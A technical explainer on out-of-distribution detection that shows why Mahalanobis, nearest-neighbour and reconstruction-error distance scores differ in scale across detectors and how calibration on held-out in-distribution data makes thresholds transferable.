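# Out-of-distribution distance scores: why they are not comparable across detectors, and how calibration makes thresholds transferable

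## How a distance score flags an input or selects an adapter

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). For a classifier trained on photographs of birds, a new photograph of a finch is ID and a chest X-ray is OOD. The classifier will still assign the X-ray to a bird species, possibly with high confidence. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) lists calling in a human, switching to a safe state, and declining to predict as the usual responses after a system detects an OOD input.

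A distance-based detector computes how far an input lies from a set of reference data, usually the training set or a summary of it, and flags the input when the distance passes a threshold. Here, "detector" means the combination of the model's features, the score formula and the reference data, so changing any of these makes a different detector. A system with several specialised sets of weights can also compute a distance for each set and use the one whose training data lies closest to the input.

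### Embeddings

Distances between raw inputs measure similarity poorly, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. Detectors instead measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a layer inside the network computes from each input. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, split a classifier into an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a linear head, which turns that vector into one number per class. Most detectors use that vector as the embedding. It has 1,024 entries in one of the image models that Müller and Hein examine. Training tends to pull inputs of the same class together in this space, so distance there is somewhat informative.

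No distance score can use information that the embedding has discarded. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, show this for classifiers whose training images all come from a single visual domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Training keeps the directions that separate the classes and suppresses the rest, including those that would reveal an image from a different domain. From a broad comparison of methods, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reach the compatible conclusion that the learned feature space largely determines how well detection works.

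### Three distance scores

$\phi(x)$ denotes the embedding of an input $x$. In the formulas below, a higher score means more OOD. Several of the original papers negate the score, so higher means more familiar, and anyone who copies a threshold from them has to reverse the inequality.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class mean, in units of the data's own covariance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it as a score for neural classifiers. From the training set they compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score of a new input is then

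$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by the variance that ID data shows along it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, write the score as a sum over the principal directions of the data, in which each direction contributes its squared deviation divided by its variance. A deviation of 2 adds only 1 to the score where the variance is 4, but it adds 16 where the variance is 0.25. An input can therefore look ordinary by plain Euclidean distance and still get a high Mahalanobis score, because it strays in a direction where ID data hardly moves. (Strictly, the formula gives a squared distance. The literature mostly leaves out the square root, which would change every value and no ranking.)

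Behind the formula stands an assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a test of normality on learned embeddings, and the embeddings failed it. Their alternative assumes no particular shape. It scales every embedding to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2$, sorts the training embeddings by their distance from the new one, and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

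$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2.$$

Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. This nearest-neighbour distance is at most 2 because it is measured between vectors of length one, while the Mahalanobis score has no upper limit.

Reconstruction error needs a second, smaller network. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars (2016), in *Expert Gate*, trained one for each task on image features, with a hidden layer of only 100 units. So narrow a code has room for the kinds of variation that occur in the task's own data and little else, and inputs from elsewhere come back distorted. With $D$ for the autoencoder, the score is the size of the distortion:

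$$s_{\text{rec}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - D(\phi(x)) \rVert_2.$$

### Flagging, selecting and falling back

The simplest rule uses one detector and one threshold $t$, and flags $x$ as OOD if $s(x) > t$. Choosing $t$ requires no OOD examples. Sun and colleagues set it so that a high fraction of ID data, typically 95%, is accepted.

Selection involves several detectors at once. An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a frozen base model for one task, and a library of adapters lets one large model serve many tasks without retraining. Something has to decide which adapter handles a given input, and this rule is the router. If adapter $j$ has a detector with score $s_j$, fitted on that adapter's own training data, the natural rule is to choose

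$$j^* = \arg\min_j \, s_j(x).$$

Aljundi and colleagues used this rule to switch between whole expert networks. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots that learn one manipulation task after another. In each layer that holds adapters, every task has its own autoencoder, and the robot's model activates the adapter linked to the autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error, so no one has to tell the robot which task it is facing. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) describes a similar router for language models. It stores a prototype for each adapter, compares it with the response the query would produce in that adapter, and picks the adapters with the highest similarity.

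A router that always picks the adapter with the smallest distance will pick one even for an input unlike anything in the library. To avoid this, the router can use the nearest adapter $j^*$ only if $s_{j^*}(x) \le t$, and otherwise leave the input to the unmodified base model. *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (Yu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The system learns eleven image datasets in sequence and keeps an autoencoder for each. When every reconstruction error exceeds the threshold, the image goes to the original CLIP, because the adapters would impair CLIP's general abilities. All tasks share one threshold, which is 0.065 in the main experiments and 0.06 when each task has only a few training examples. Yu and colleagues name this as a limitation and expect a single threshold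 to cause errors as the number of tasks grows.

A system can also decide when to fall back to the base model without using a distance. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026), a language model uses an adapter only if the entropy of the first generated token is below a threshold. Otherwise the base model answers. The entropy measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible tokens.

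### Measuring a detector

A detector's false-alarm rate at a given threshold is the share of ID inputs it flags as OOD, and its detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the trade-off between detecting OOD inputs and wrongly flagging ID inputs over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. A detector that separates the two groups completely gets 100%, and one with uninformative scores gets 50%.

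FPR@95 describes one point on the curve. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then measures the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. If that threshold flags 50 of 1,000 ID images and 700 of 1,000 OOD images, the false-alarm rate is 5%, the detection rate is 70%, and FPR@95 is 30%.

Below, FPR@95 always refers to accepted OOD inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and "positive" here means ID, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, not a false alarm as most people would assume. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the metric this way, and so does *In or Out?* (2023), which counts "falsely accepted OOD inputs". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) instead makes OOD the positive class, so the threshold catches a set share of the OOD inputs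 and the metric is the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, does the same. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the metric as OOD samples mistaken for ID but then links it to a "propensity for false alarms".

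FPR@95 varies widely with the features and the kind of OOD input. Müller and Hein compared two strong ImageNet classifiers, using the Mahalanobis score and the same OOD images for both. The more accurate classifier was the worse detector, accepting 58.2% of those images while the other accepted 31.3%. Yang and colleagues report a wider gap within one general-purpose image encoder, DINOv2. Its FPR@95 was 1.09% for images from a foreign domain and 81.21% for images of unseen classes from the familiar domain.

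### Ranking within a detector, values across detectors

Multiplying all of a detector's scores by ten keeps the inputs in the same order, so AUROC does not change. FPR@95 does not change either, because its threshold is reset to the new 95% point. But with the old threshold, the detector would flag nearly every input. A score can therefore rank inputs very well within one detector while its numerical value means nothing in another, and neither of these standard metrics measures that difference.

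Unlike a benchmark, a deployed detector needs a threshold before its inputs arrive. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) sets the deployment threshold on 1,000 held-out ID images. The benchmark version of FPR@95 instead takes its threshold from the ID images under evaluation, which guarantees that 95% of them are classified as ID.

Researchers who use several detectors together run into the problem of scale. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) standardises two OOD scores before adding them, noting that they "live on unrelated scales". Aljundi and colleagues warned in 2016 that autoencoders whose inputs had been standardised differently would give "non-comparable reconstruction errors", and they standardised the inputs of every autoencoder with the same ImageNet statistics. Römer and colleagues write that comparing the losses of autoencoders trained on different data "requires normalization".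 They normalise when deciding whether a new task needs a new adapter, but their router compares the raw errors.

In an invented example, detector A scores inputs for one adapter and detector B for another. On their own ID inputs, A's scores average about 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and B's average about 100 with a standard deviation of 30. This gap need not reflect a difference in quality, since the model, layer, adapter and reference data all affect the size of a distance. A shared threshold of 20 would accept practically every ID input for A and flag nearly every ID input for B.

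Suppose an input scores 14 in A and 130 in B. Under the lowest-score rule, it would go to A's adapter. But 14 is higher than A's usual score and 130 is higher than B's, so it is unclear whether the input should go to A, to B, or to the base model.

Score calibration maps each detector's raw scores to a common scale, using held-out in-distribution (ID) examples called the calibration set. In machine learning, "calibration" more commonly refers to class probabilities. A classifier is calibrated in that sense if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Such a classifier can still have embedding distances in arbitrary units, and putting those distances on a common scale doesn't calibrate its class probabilities. Lee and colleagues use the word in a third sense. Their "calibration techniques" perturb the input slightly and combine scores from several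 layers to push ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs further apart, which improves the ranking but leaves the units arbitrary.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, use one image model to detect OOD inputs in several unrelated domains. They observe that "raw OOD scores exhibit domain-dependent scale", so they calibrate the scores for a single shared threshold by standardising them with about 100 ID examples from each domain. They report an average AUROC of 93.7% over twelve pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Standardising cannot have contributed to that figure, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive one does not change the order of the inputs within each pair. Any benefit would appear only in each domain's false-alarm rate under the shared threshold.

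## Why the same distance means different things in different detectors

The hypothetical detectors A and B had average scores of 10 and 100 on their own ordinary inputs. A difference in embedding dimension alone can produce a tenfold gap like this. Scores also depend on how many examples the detector was fitted on, how much the embedding vectors vary in length, which layer they come from, and how large the autoencoder is. Most of these effects are large enough to make one detector's threshold unusable on another.

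### Dimension

Suppose the ID embeddings of a class follow a Gaussian distribution with $d$ dimensions, and the detector uses the exact mean and covariance. Dividing the deviation along each principal direction by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable $Z_i$. The Mahalanobis score is then a sum of $d$ squares:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} Z_i^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s] = d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(s) = 2d.$$

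Each square averages 1, so the sum averages $d$, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Identifying Formulaic Clusters in Textual Data* (2025) derives. The sum follows a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) gives as a standard result. This distribution depends on the model and the data only through the number of dimensions.

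| | $d = 64$ | $d = 768$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average ID score | 64 | 768 |
| Standard deviation | 11.3 | 39.2 |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | 84 | 834 |

Swapping the two detectors' thresholds makes both useless. With a threshold of 84, the 768-dimensional detector flags every ID input, because its average ID score is 17 standard deviations above that threshold. With a threshold of 834, the 64-dimensional detector raises no false alarms but misses nearly all OOD inputs. Shifting ID inputs by $\delta$ standard deviations raises their average score by $\delta^2$. In the 64-dimensional detector, a shift of about 4.5 standard deviations therefore raises the average to the original threshold of 84, but reaching 834 takes a shift of about 28.

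Dividing each score by $d$ brings both averages to 1, but the thresholds still differ, at 1.31 and 1.09, because the relative spread shrinks as dimensions are added. A threshold of 1.09 would flag about 30% of ID inputs in the smaller detector, and a threshold of 1.31 would flag practically none in the larger one.

(A detector with several classes takes the smallest distance over all class means, which can only lower the score. Where the classes lie far apart, the nearest mean is nearly always the input's own, and the calculation stands.)

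The nominal dimension can also be the wrong number to use in the formula. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) fitted Mahalanobis detectors to embeddings from three pretrained CLIP-type image models, which have 512 to 768 dimensions. They argue that a single dataset may occupy only part of such a space. The variance in the unused directions is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies noise. They therefore keep only the $k$ highest-variance directions, enough to retain 99% of the total variance, or 95% where the variances tail off slowly. This method outperformed both Euclidean distance and the full Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

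Even on one model, the number of directions kept, $k$, differs between datasets. Under the Gaussian calculation, the average score is then $k$ instead of $d$. If one dataset kept 100 directions and another kept 300, their 5% thresholds would be about 124 and 341, even though both detectors used the same layer of the same network.

### Estimation noise

Every detector estimates its covariance from $n$ examples, and the inverse of an estimated covariance is too large on average. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) attributes the problem to the small eigenvalues, which are the variances along directions in which the data vary little. When $n$ is close to the number of dimensions, the estimates of these variances are poor, and inverting them greatly magnifies the errors.

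For Gaussian data the size of the effect has an exact formula. Let the detector estimate one mean and one covariance, with the usual divisor of $n-1$. A fresh ID input deviates from the estimated mean slightly more than from the true one, by a factor of $(n+1)/n$ in the squared distance. The estimated inverse covariance overshoots by an average factor of $(n-1)/(n-d-2)$. Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}[s_{\text{fresh}}] = \frac{d\,(n+1)(n-1)}{n\,(n-d-2)}.$$

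The examples used for fitting behave differently. Adding up their scores gives exactly $d(n-1)$, whatever the data look like, because the estimated covariance is built from those same deviations. Their average is therefore $d(n-1)/n$, just under $d$. For $d = 768$:

| Examples used for fitting | Average score of training inputs | Average score of fresh ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 767 | 20,480 |
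| 1,000 | 767 | 3,339 |
| 5,000 | 768 | 908 |
| 50,000 | 768 | 780 |

At $n = 1{,}000$, the training scores can't be used to set a threshold for new inputs. Each example pulls the mean and covariance towards itself, so no training score can exceed $(n-1)^2/n$, which is 998 here. Fresh ID inputs average 3,339 with a standard deviation of about 356, so even a threshold of 998 would flag essentially all of them. With 50,000 examples, the bias is only 12 points in 768, but the standard deviation is only about 40, so the textbook threshold of 834 would flag about 9% of fresh ID inputs instead of 5%.

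A threshold therefore has to be set on held-out ID examples that were not used to estimate the mean or the covariance. Industrial statistics has long distinguished between points used in that estimation and new ones. Factories plot the same squared distance on control charts to detect when a process is going wrong. When the plotted points were also used to estimate the mean and covariance, the documentation from statistics software maker JMP bases the limit on a beta distribution, which has a maximum. It gives a separate formula for new observations that are independent of the historical data. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* makes the same distinction.

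A threshold set on held-out scores is valid only for the exact detector that produced them. Someone with 1,000 examples might fit the detector on 800, set the threshold on the other 200, and then refit on all 1,000 to use all the data. The refit lowers the average ID score from about 20,480 to 3,339, so the old threshold would now accept nearly anything.

With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse at all. Adapters trained on small datasets can easily end up here. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) studies systems that classify what a user is asking for, with as few as five training examples per class, and finds that the Mahalanobis score detects OOD requests poorly when 60 data points supply the covariance. One of the remedies it considers is shrinkage, which blends the estimate $\hat\Sigma$ with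 a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I.$$

The fraction $tr(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance per direction. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses $\alpha$ to minimise the expected squared error of the blended matrix.

Shrinkage stabilizes the score but changes its scale again. If the average variance is 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a direction with variance 0.01 is treated as if its variance were 0.109, so it adds about 0.09 to the average score instead of 1. Two adapters with different amounts of data will usually get different values of $\alpha$, and their scores will differ in size for that reason alone.

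### Reference-set size

A nearest-neighbour detector's scores depend directly on how many reference examples it holds, even though it estimates no covariance. More examples fill the space more densely, so the closest one to an input is nearer.

How much nearer depends on the intrinsic dimension $m$, the number of directions in which the data vary around a given point. A crumpled sheet of paper has intrinsic dimension 2 although it sits in three-dimensional space. Within a small radius $r$, the expected number of reference examples is proportional to $n\rho r^m$, where $\rho$ is the local density of the data. Setting that number equal to $k$ and solving for the radius gives the typical distance to the $k$-th neighbour:

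$$r_k \propto \left(\frac{k}{n\,\rho}\right)^{1/m}.$$

Suppose one adapter has 990 reference examples and another has 10 from an equally dense distribution. The distances in the smaller set are longer by a factor of $99^{1/m}$, which is about 10 for $m = 2$, 2.5 for $m = 5$, 1.6 for $m = 10$ and 1.1 for $m = 50$.

Even the small increase in the last figure matters, because neighbour distances also vary less from one input to the next in high dimensions. The threshold therefore sits close to the typical distance, and a small increase is enough to exceed it. If the density is the same around every input, the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the number of dimensions $m$. With $k = 1$, a detector flags an input when no reference example lies within the threshold radius. If all 990 examples fall outside that radius with probability 0.05, then 10 examples all fall outside it with probability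 $0.05^{10/990}$, or 0.97, so the borrowed threshold flags 97% of ID inputs.

Changing $k$ has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues used values of 50 and 200, which are 0.1% and 0.4% of their training images. For an adapter with 100 examples, $k = 50$ would give the distance to the median example, and $k = 200$ would be impossible. The density $\rho$ also matters, because domains with naturally sparse embeddings have longer distances for the same $n$.

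The intrinsic dimension can be estimated from neighbour distances themselves. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use the estimator

$$\hat m = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},$$

where $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th neighbour. If the logarithms average $-0.1$, the estimate is 10. The formula inverts the relation above: in many dimensions most of the $k$ neighbours lie almost as far away as the last one, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large.

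### Feature norms and unequal classes

An embedding's norm is its length as a vector. If one model's embeddings are five times as long as another's but otherwise identical, its Euclidean distances and reconstruction errors are also five times as large. Sun and colleagues avoid this by scaling every embedding to length one. The Mahalanobis score does not change when all embeddings are scaled equally, because the covariance grows by the same factor as the squared deviations and the two cancel. It is still sensitive to norms that vary from input to input.

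Müller and Hein found that embedding norms vary much more than the Gaussian model predicts. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, nearly all vectors have about the same length. When Müller and Hein sampled from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, the norms of the samples hardly varied within each class. The real norms varied widely, both within and between classes, and had long tails. Plots of the centred embeddings against a normal distribution also showed heavy tails.

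Even a small variation of this kind greatly widens the spread of scores. Suppose the squared deviation of each 768-dimensional ID embedding is multiplied by a random factor that averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average score is still 768, but its standard deviation rises from 39 to about 159. The chi-square threshold of 834 then flags roughly a third of ID inputs.

A related problem is that the shared covariance matrix fits some classes better than others. At a threshold of 834, about 60% of inputs would be flagged from a class whose variance is 10% above the shared value in every direction, and almost none from a class 10% below it. Müller and Hein measured the mean squared relative difference between the variance of single classes and the shared variance. For SwinV2-B it was 0.26, so in a random direction the typical class was off by about 50%. For a vision transformer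 trained with augreg, a tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation, it was 0.05, or about 22%. These differences partly cancel when the score adds up all directions, but they still made rejections uneven across classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the images SwinV2-B rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. With around 50 test images per class, evenly spread rejections would have come from about 900.

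Long embeddings tended to get high scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the image was OOD. Müller and Hein tested this by lengthening and shortening the OOD embeddings while leaving the ID ones unchanged. When the OOD embeddings were twice their original length, the detector caught every OOD image. When they were half their original length, or even shrunk to the zero vector, it accepted all of them. This dependence on length probably explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings.

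Mahalanobis++ fixes this by dividing each embedding by its norm before estimating the means and the covariance, and doing the same to every test input. Across 44 ImageNet models, the average FPR@95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. SwinV2-B went from failing 10 of 17 tests with synthetic images to failing none. The exceptions included two augreg transformers, whose norms were already well behaved.

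The augreg models also show that small changes in training can change a detector's performance. Another transformer had the same architecture and started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the original, but was fine-tuned differently, in particular with a different learning rate and augmentations. It classified images slightly better, but its FPR@95 with the plain Mahalanobis score was 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for the original.

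Janiak and colleagues found similar sensitivity to training in a revised version of their 2025 study *Dissecting Mahalanobis*. Across twelve image models, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted between 25.3% and 45.7% of OOD images (FPR@95). A standard vision transformer trained only on ImageNet's usual thousand classes had the 45.7% rate, which fell to 35.7% when the model was first pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. But in the EVA02 model family, the version with the larger pretraining set had the higher rate, 40.8% against 37.6%.

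To trace the cause, they split the score into two factors. With $\delta$ for the embedding's deviation from the class mean, $\lambda_i$ for the variance along principal direction $i$, and $p_i$ for the share of the squared deviation that falls in that direction,

$$s = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \times \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The first factor is the size of the deviation. The second, called stretch, is large when the deviation points in directions where ID data hardly vary. How much each factor varied on ID data differed substantially between models. The two factors usually offset each other in part, because large deviations tended to fall in high-variance directions. If the Gaussian assumption held exactly, the variance of the logarithm of the score would be about $2/d$ for every model, so models with the same embedding dimension $d$ would have the same relative spread.

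Janiak and colleagues also generalised the normalisation by dividing each embedding by its norm raised to a power $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and a $\beta$ of 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best value varied widely with the model and the OOD dataset, and was sometimes negative. Choosing $\beta$ for each model from ID data alone lowered the average FPR@95 to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for full normalisation and 37.2% for none.

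FPR@95 resets the threshold for each model, so neither group tested a shared threshold. The evidence for unequal thresholds comes from their ID measurements, which show heavy tails, mismatched class variances and unequal spread of the scores. Normalising the embeddings reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. In one of the models Müller and Hein examined, the squared variance mismatch fell only from 0.23 to 0.18.

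### Layers and autoencoders

Some detectors, including the original one by Lee and colleagues, also use earlier layers, and a threshold from one layer may not suit another. If an early layer has 256 dimensions and a late one has 1,024, their 5% thresholds under the Gaussian calculation are about 294 and 1,100. Many transformers have the same width throughout, which removes this difference, but their layers can still differ in norm, intrinsic dimension and number of unused directions.

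For reconstruction error, the size of the autoencoder's hidden code matters as well. The linear case can be solved exactly. The best linear autoencoder with $k$ hidden units is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA): it keeps the $k$ directions with the highest variance and drops the others. Its average squared error on the data is the sum of the variances it drops,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-D(\phi(x))\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d}\lambda_i.$$

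Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier choose $k$ in their PCA projections to preserve a set share of the variance. Suppose the total variance is 100. An autoencoder that preserves 95% of it leaves an average squared error of 5, or a typical distance of 2.2. One that preserves 99% leaves a typical distance of 1. At a threshold of 2, the smaller autoencoder would flag its typical ID input, while the larger one would flag only inputs with more than twice its typical distance. Even when the share is fixed, the distance depends on the layer's total variance. In a layer with a total variance of 2,500, preserving 95% leaves a typical distance of 11.

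Capacity also affects how well the score detects OOD inputs. As $k$ grows, the autoencoder reproduces them better too, and at $k = d$ the error is zero for every input. Nonlinear autoencoders have no such simple formula, and their errors also depend on training time and the amount of training data. An autoencoder that has memorised a small training set reproduces those examples far better than new ones, so its threshold has to be set on held-out data, for the same reason as a Mahalanobis threshold.

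### Shift, scale and shape

All of these causes change the distribution of a detector's scores on its own ID inputs. Two such distributions can differ in three ways. A shift adds a constant to every score, and a change of scale multiplies every score by a constant. The distributions differ in shape if no combination of these turns one into the other, for example because one has a heavier upper tail.

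| Cause | Effect on the ID scores |
|---|---|
| More dimensions (Mahalanobis) | Shift and scale, with a slight change of shape |
| Fewer examples for the covariance | Shift and scale, with a longer upper tail |
| Fewer reference examples (nearest neighbour) | Scale only, if the intrinsic dimension is the same |
| Different intrinsic dimension (nearest neighbour) | Scale and shape |
| Longer embeddings throughout | Scale only for Euclidean distance and reconstruction error, none for Mahalanobis |
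| Norms that vary between inputs (Mahalanobis) | Scale and shape |
| Different layer or autoencoder size | Usually all three |

Dividing scores by their ID average corrects a pure change of scale, such as the one between 10 and 990 reference examples. It fails when the scores also shift, as they do between the detectors with 64 and 768 dimensions. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation corrects both. This would give those two detectors 5% thresholds of 1.74 and 1.67, which are close enough for most purposes.

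Standardizing scores does not remove differences in the shape of their distributions, which matter most when the target false-alarm rate is low. A threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean gives 0.1% false alarms if the scores follow a normal distribution. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a heavier tail, the same threshold gives about 1.7%. Replacing each score with its rank among held-out ID scores removes differences in shift, scale and shape, because ranks depend only on order.

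Even converting distances to ranks does not correct for differences between classes or neighbourhoods within a single detector. A threshold that flags 5% of all ID inputs can flag 60% of one class and almost none of another. Correcting this requires a separate adjustment for each class or neighbourhood.

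## How to test whether a threshold transfers, and what tests have found

Two detectors can both get perfect benchmark results even though no single threshold works for both. Suppose detector A gives ID inputs scores of 8 to 12 and OOD inputs scores of 15 to 20, while detector B gives ID inputs scores of 40 to 160 and OOD inputs scores of 200 or more. Each has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of 0%. Any threshold between 12 and 15 separates the two groups in A, and any between 160 and 200 separates them in B, but these ranges do not overlap.

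### What AUROC and FPR@95 leave out

AUROC stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, not just multiplication by a constant. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, so

$$P\big(g(s_{\text{OOD}}) > g(s_{\text{ID}})\big) = P\big(s_{\text{OOD}} > s_{\text{ID}}\big).$$

Taking the logarithm of every distance, for example, changes every threshold but neither AUROC nor FPR@95.

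*OOD-RL-Bench* even resets the threshold for each kind of anomaly, using that anomaly's own scores, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

Pooling the scores of several detectors before computing AUROC does reveal the mismatch. Every OOD input from A scores below every ID input from B, but the other three kinds of pair are ordered correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 75% with equal numbers of inputs from A and B. For $K$ perfect detectors whose score ranges don't overlap, it is $(K+1)/(2K)$, or 55% for ten detectors. Pooled AUROC still doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, and one bad detector among many barely changes it.

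### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, proposed a metric that takes the threshold into account. They plot the false-alarm rate $F(t)$ and the miss rate $M(t)$, the share of OOD inputs accepted, against the threshold $t$. The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is the average of the two areas:

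$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 F(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 M(t)\,dt\right).$$

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0%, and an uninformative one has 50%. Among nine simulated detectors, three had an AUROC of 100%, but their AUTCs were 5.2%, 29.5% and 42.7%. The second and third work only if the threshold is set precisely.

The formula has a simpler form that makes its limits clearer. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under $F$ equals the mean ID score $\mu_{\text{ID}}$, and the area under $M$ equals 1 minus the mean OOD score $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$. So

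$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\mu_{\text{OOD}} - \mu_{\text{ID}})}{2}.$$

AUTC measures how far apart the two means are, but not where on the scale they lie. A detector with means of 0.1 and 0.4 has an AUTC of 0.35, and so does one with means of 0.6 and 0.9. If the scores stay close to their means, each detector works well with its own threshold but not with the other's.

AUTC also requires distances to be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, and the result depends on the rescaling method. If the ID mean is 10, the OOD mean is 30 and the highest score is 50, dividing by the highest score gives an AUTC of 0.30. If a single extra input scores 500, the AUTC rises to about 0.48, although the detector hasn't changed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and weights misses and false alarms equally.

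They also recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold and using the same threshold for every OOD dataset. They tried this with two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One used ODIN, a score based on the classifier's confidence. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it missed 4.3% of images from a reduced version of ImageNet, 11.4% of scene photographs and 50.9% of house numbers. With a threshold chosen for the house numbers, it would have missed 18.5% of them and wrongly flagged 18.5% of ID images.

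The second classifier used SNGP, a method whose features preserve distances between inputs. It missed 14.1%, 5.0% and 5.0% of the same three sets at its own 95% threshold. Each classifier was always tested on the same ID images, so only the detection rate could vary between OOD datasets.

### The frozen-threshold test

A test of transfer between detectors has to change the detector and its ID data too. It can go as follows:

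1. Fit each detector and set aside ID examples that played no part in the fitting.
2. On detector $i$'s held-out ID scores, choose the threshold $t_i$ that gives a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Freeze $t_i$ and apply it to every other detector $j$, using $j$'s own ID and OOD test inputs.
4. Repeat with each detector as the source.

Each pair of detectors then has a false-alarm rate and a detection rate:

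$$F_{i\to j} = P\big(s_j(x) > t_i \mid x \text{ is ID for } j\big), \qquad D_{i\to j} = P\big(s_j(x) > t_i \mid x \text{ is OOD for } j\big).$$

The cases with $i = j$ test whether the threshold holds on new data from its own domain. If it fails there, the other cases provide little evidence about transfer.

The worst false-alarm rate and the worst detection rate are more useful than averages, which can hide a failure. For example, when the Gaussian detectors with 64 and 768 dimensions swap thresholds, their false-alarm rates are about 0% and 100%, which average to 50% even though neither detector has a rate near that. Both worst-case rates are necessary because a threshold that flags nothing produces no false alarms but also detects nothing.

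It also helps to report results after resetting each detector's threshold for the same $\alpha$. The difference between these results and those with the frozen threshold shows how much performance is lost by sharing a threshold. Any errors that remain after the reset come from how the detector ranks inputs.

*Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) makes this comparison for Mahalanobis scores. Its first version set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of 120 reference records and described this as a shared false-positive rate of 0.1%. But 120 records are too few to estimate rates much below 1%, and their 99.9th percentile is almost the same as their highest score. The revised version reports results both with the original threshold and with each method recalibrated to the same observed false-positive rate on held-out normal records.

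*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, finds the threshold each data source would need to reach the target false-alarm rate, then reports how much these thresholds vary around the global one. This spread is in score units, so its practical effect depends on how the scores are distributed. A difference of 0.05 is harmless if almost no ID inputs score between the two thresholds, but serious if a third of them do. Reporting error rates at the frozen threshold avoids this problem.

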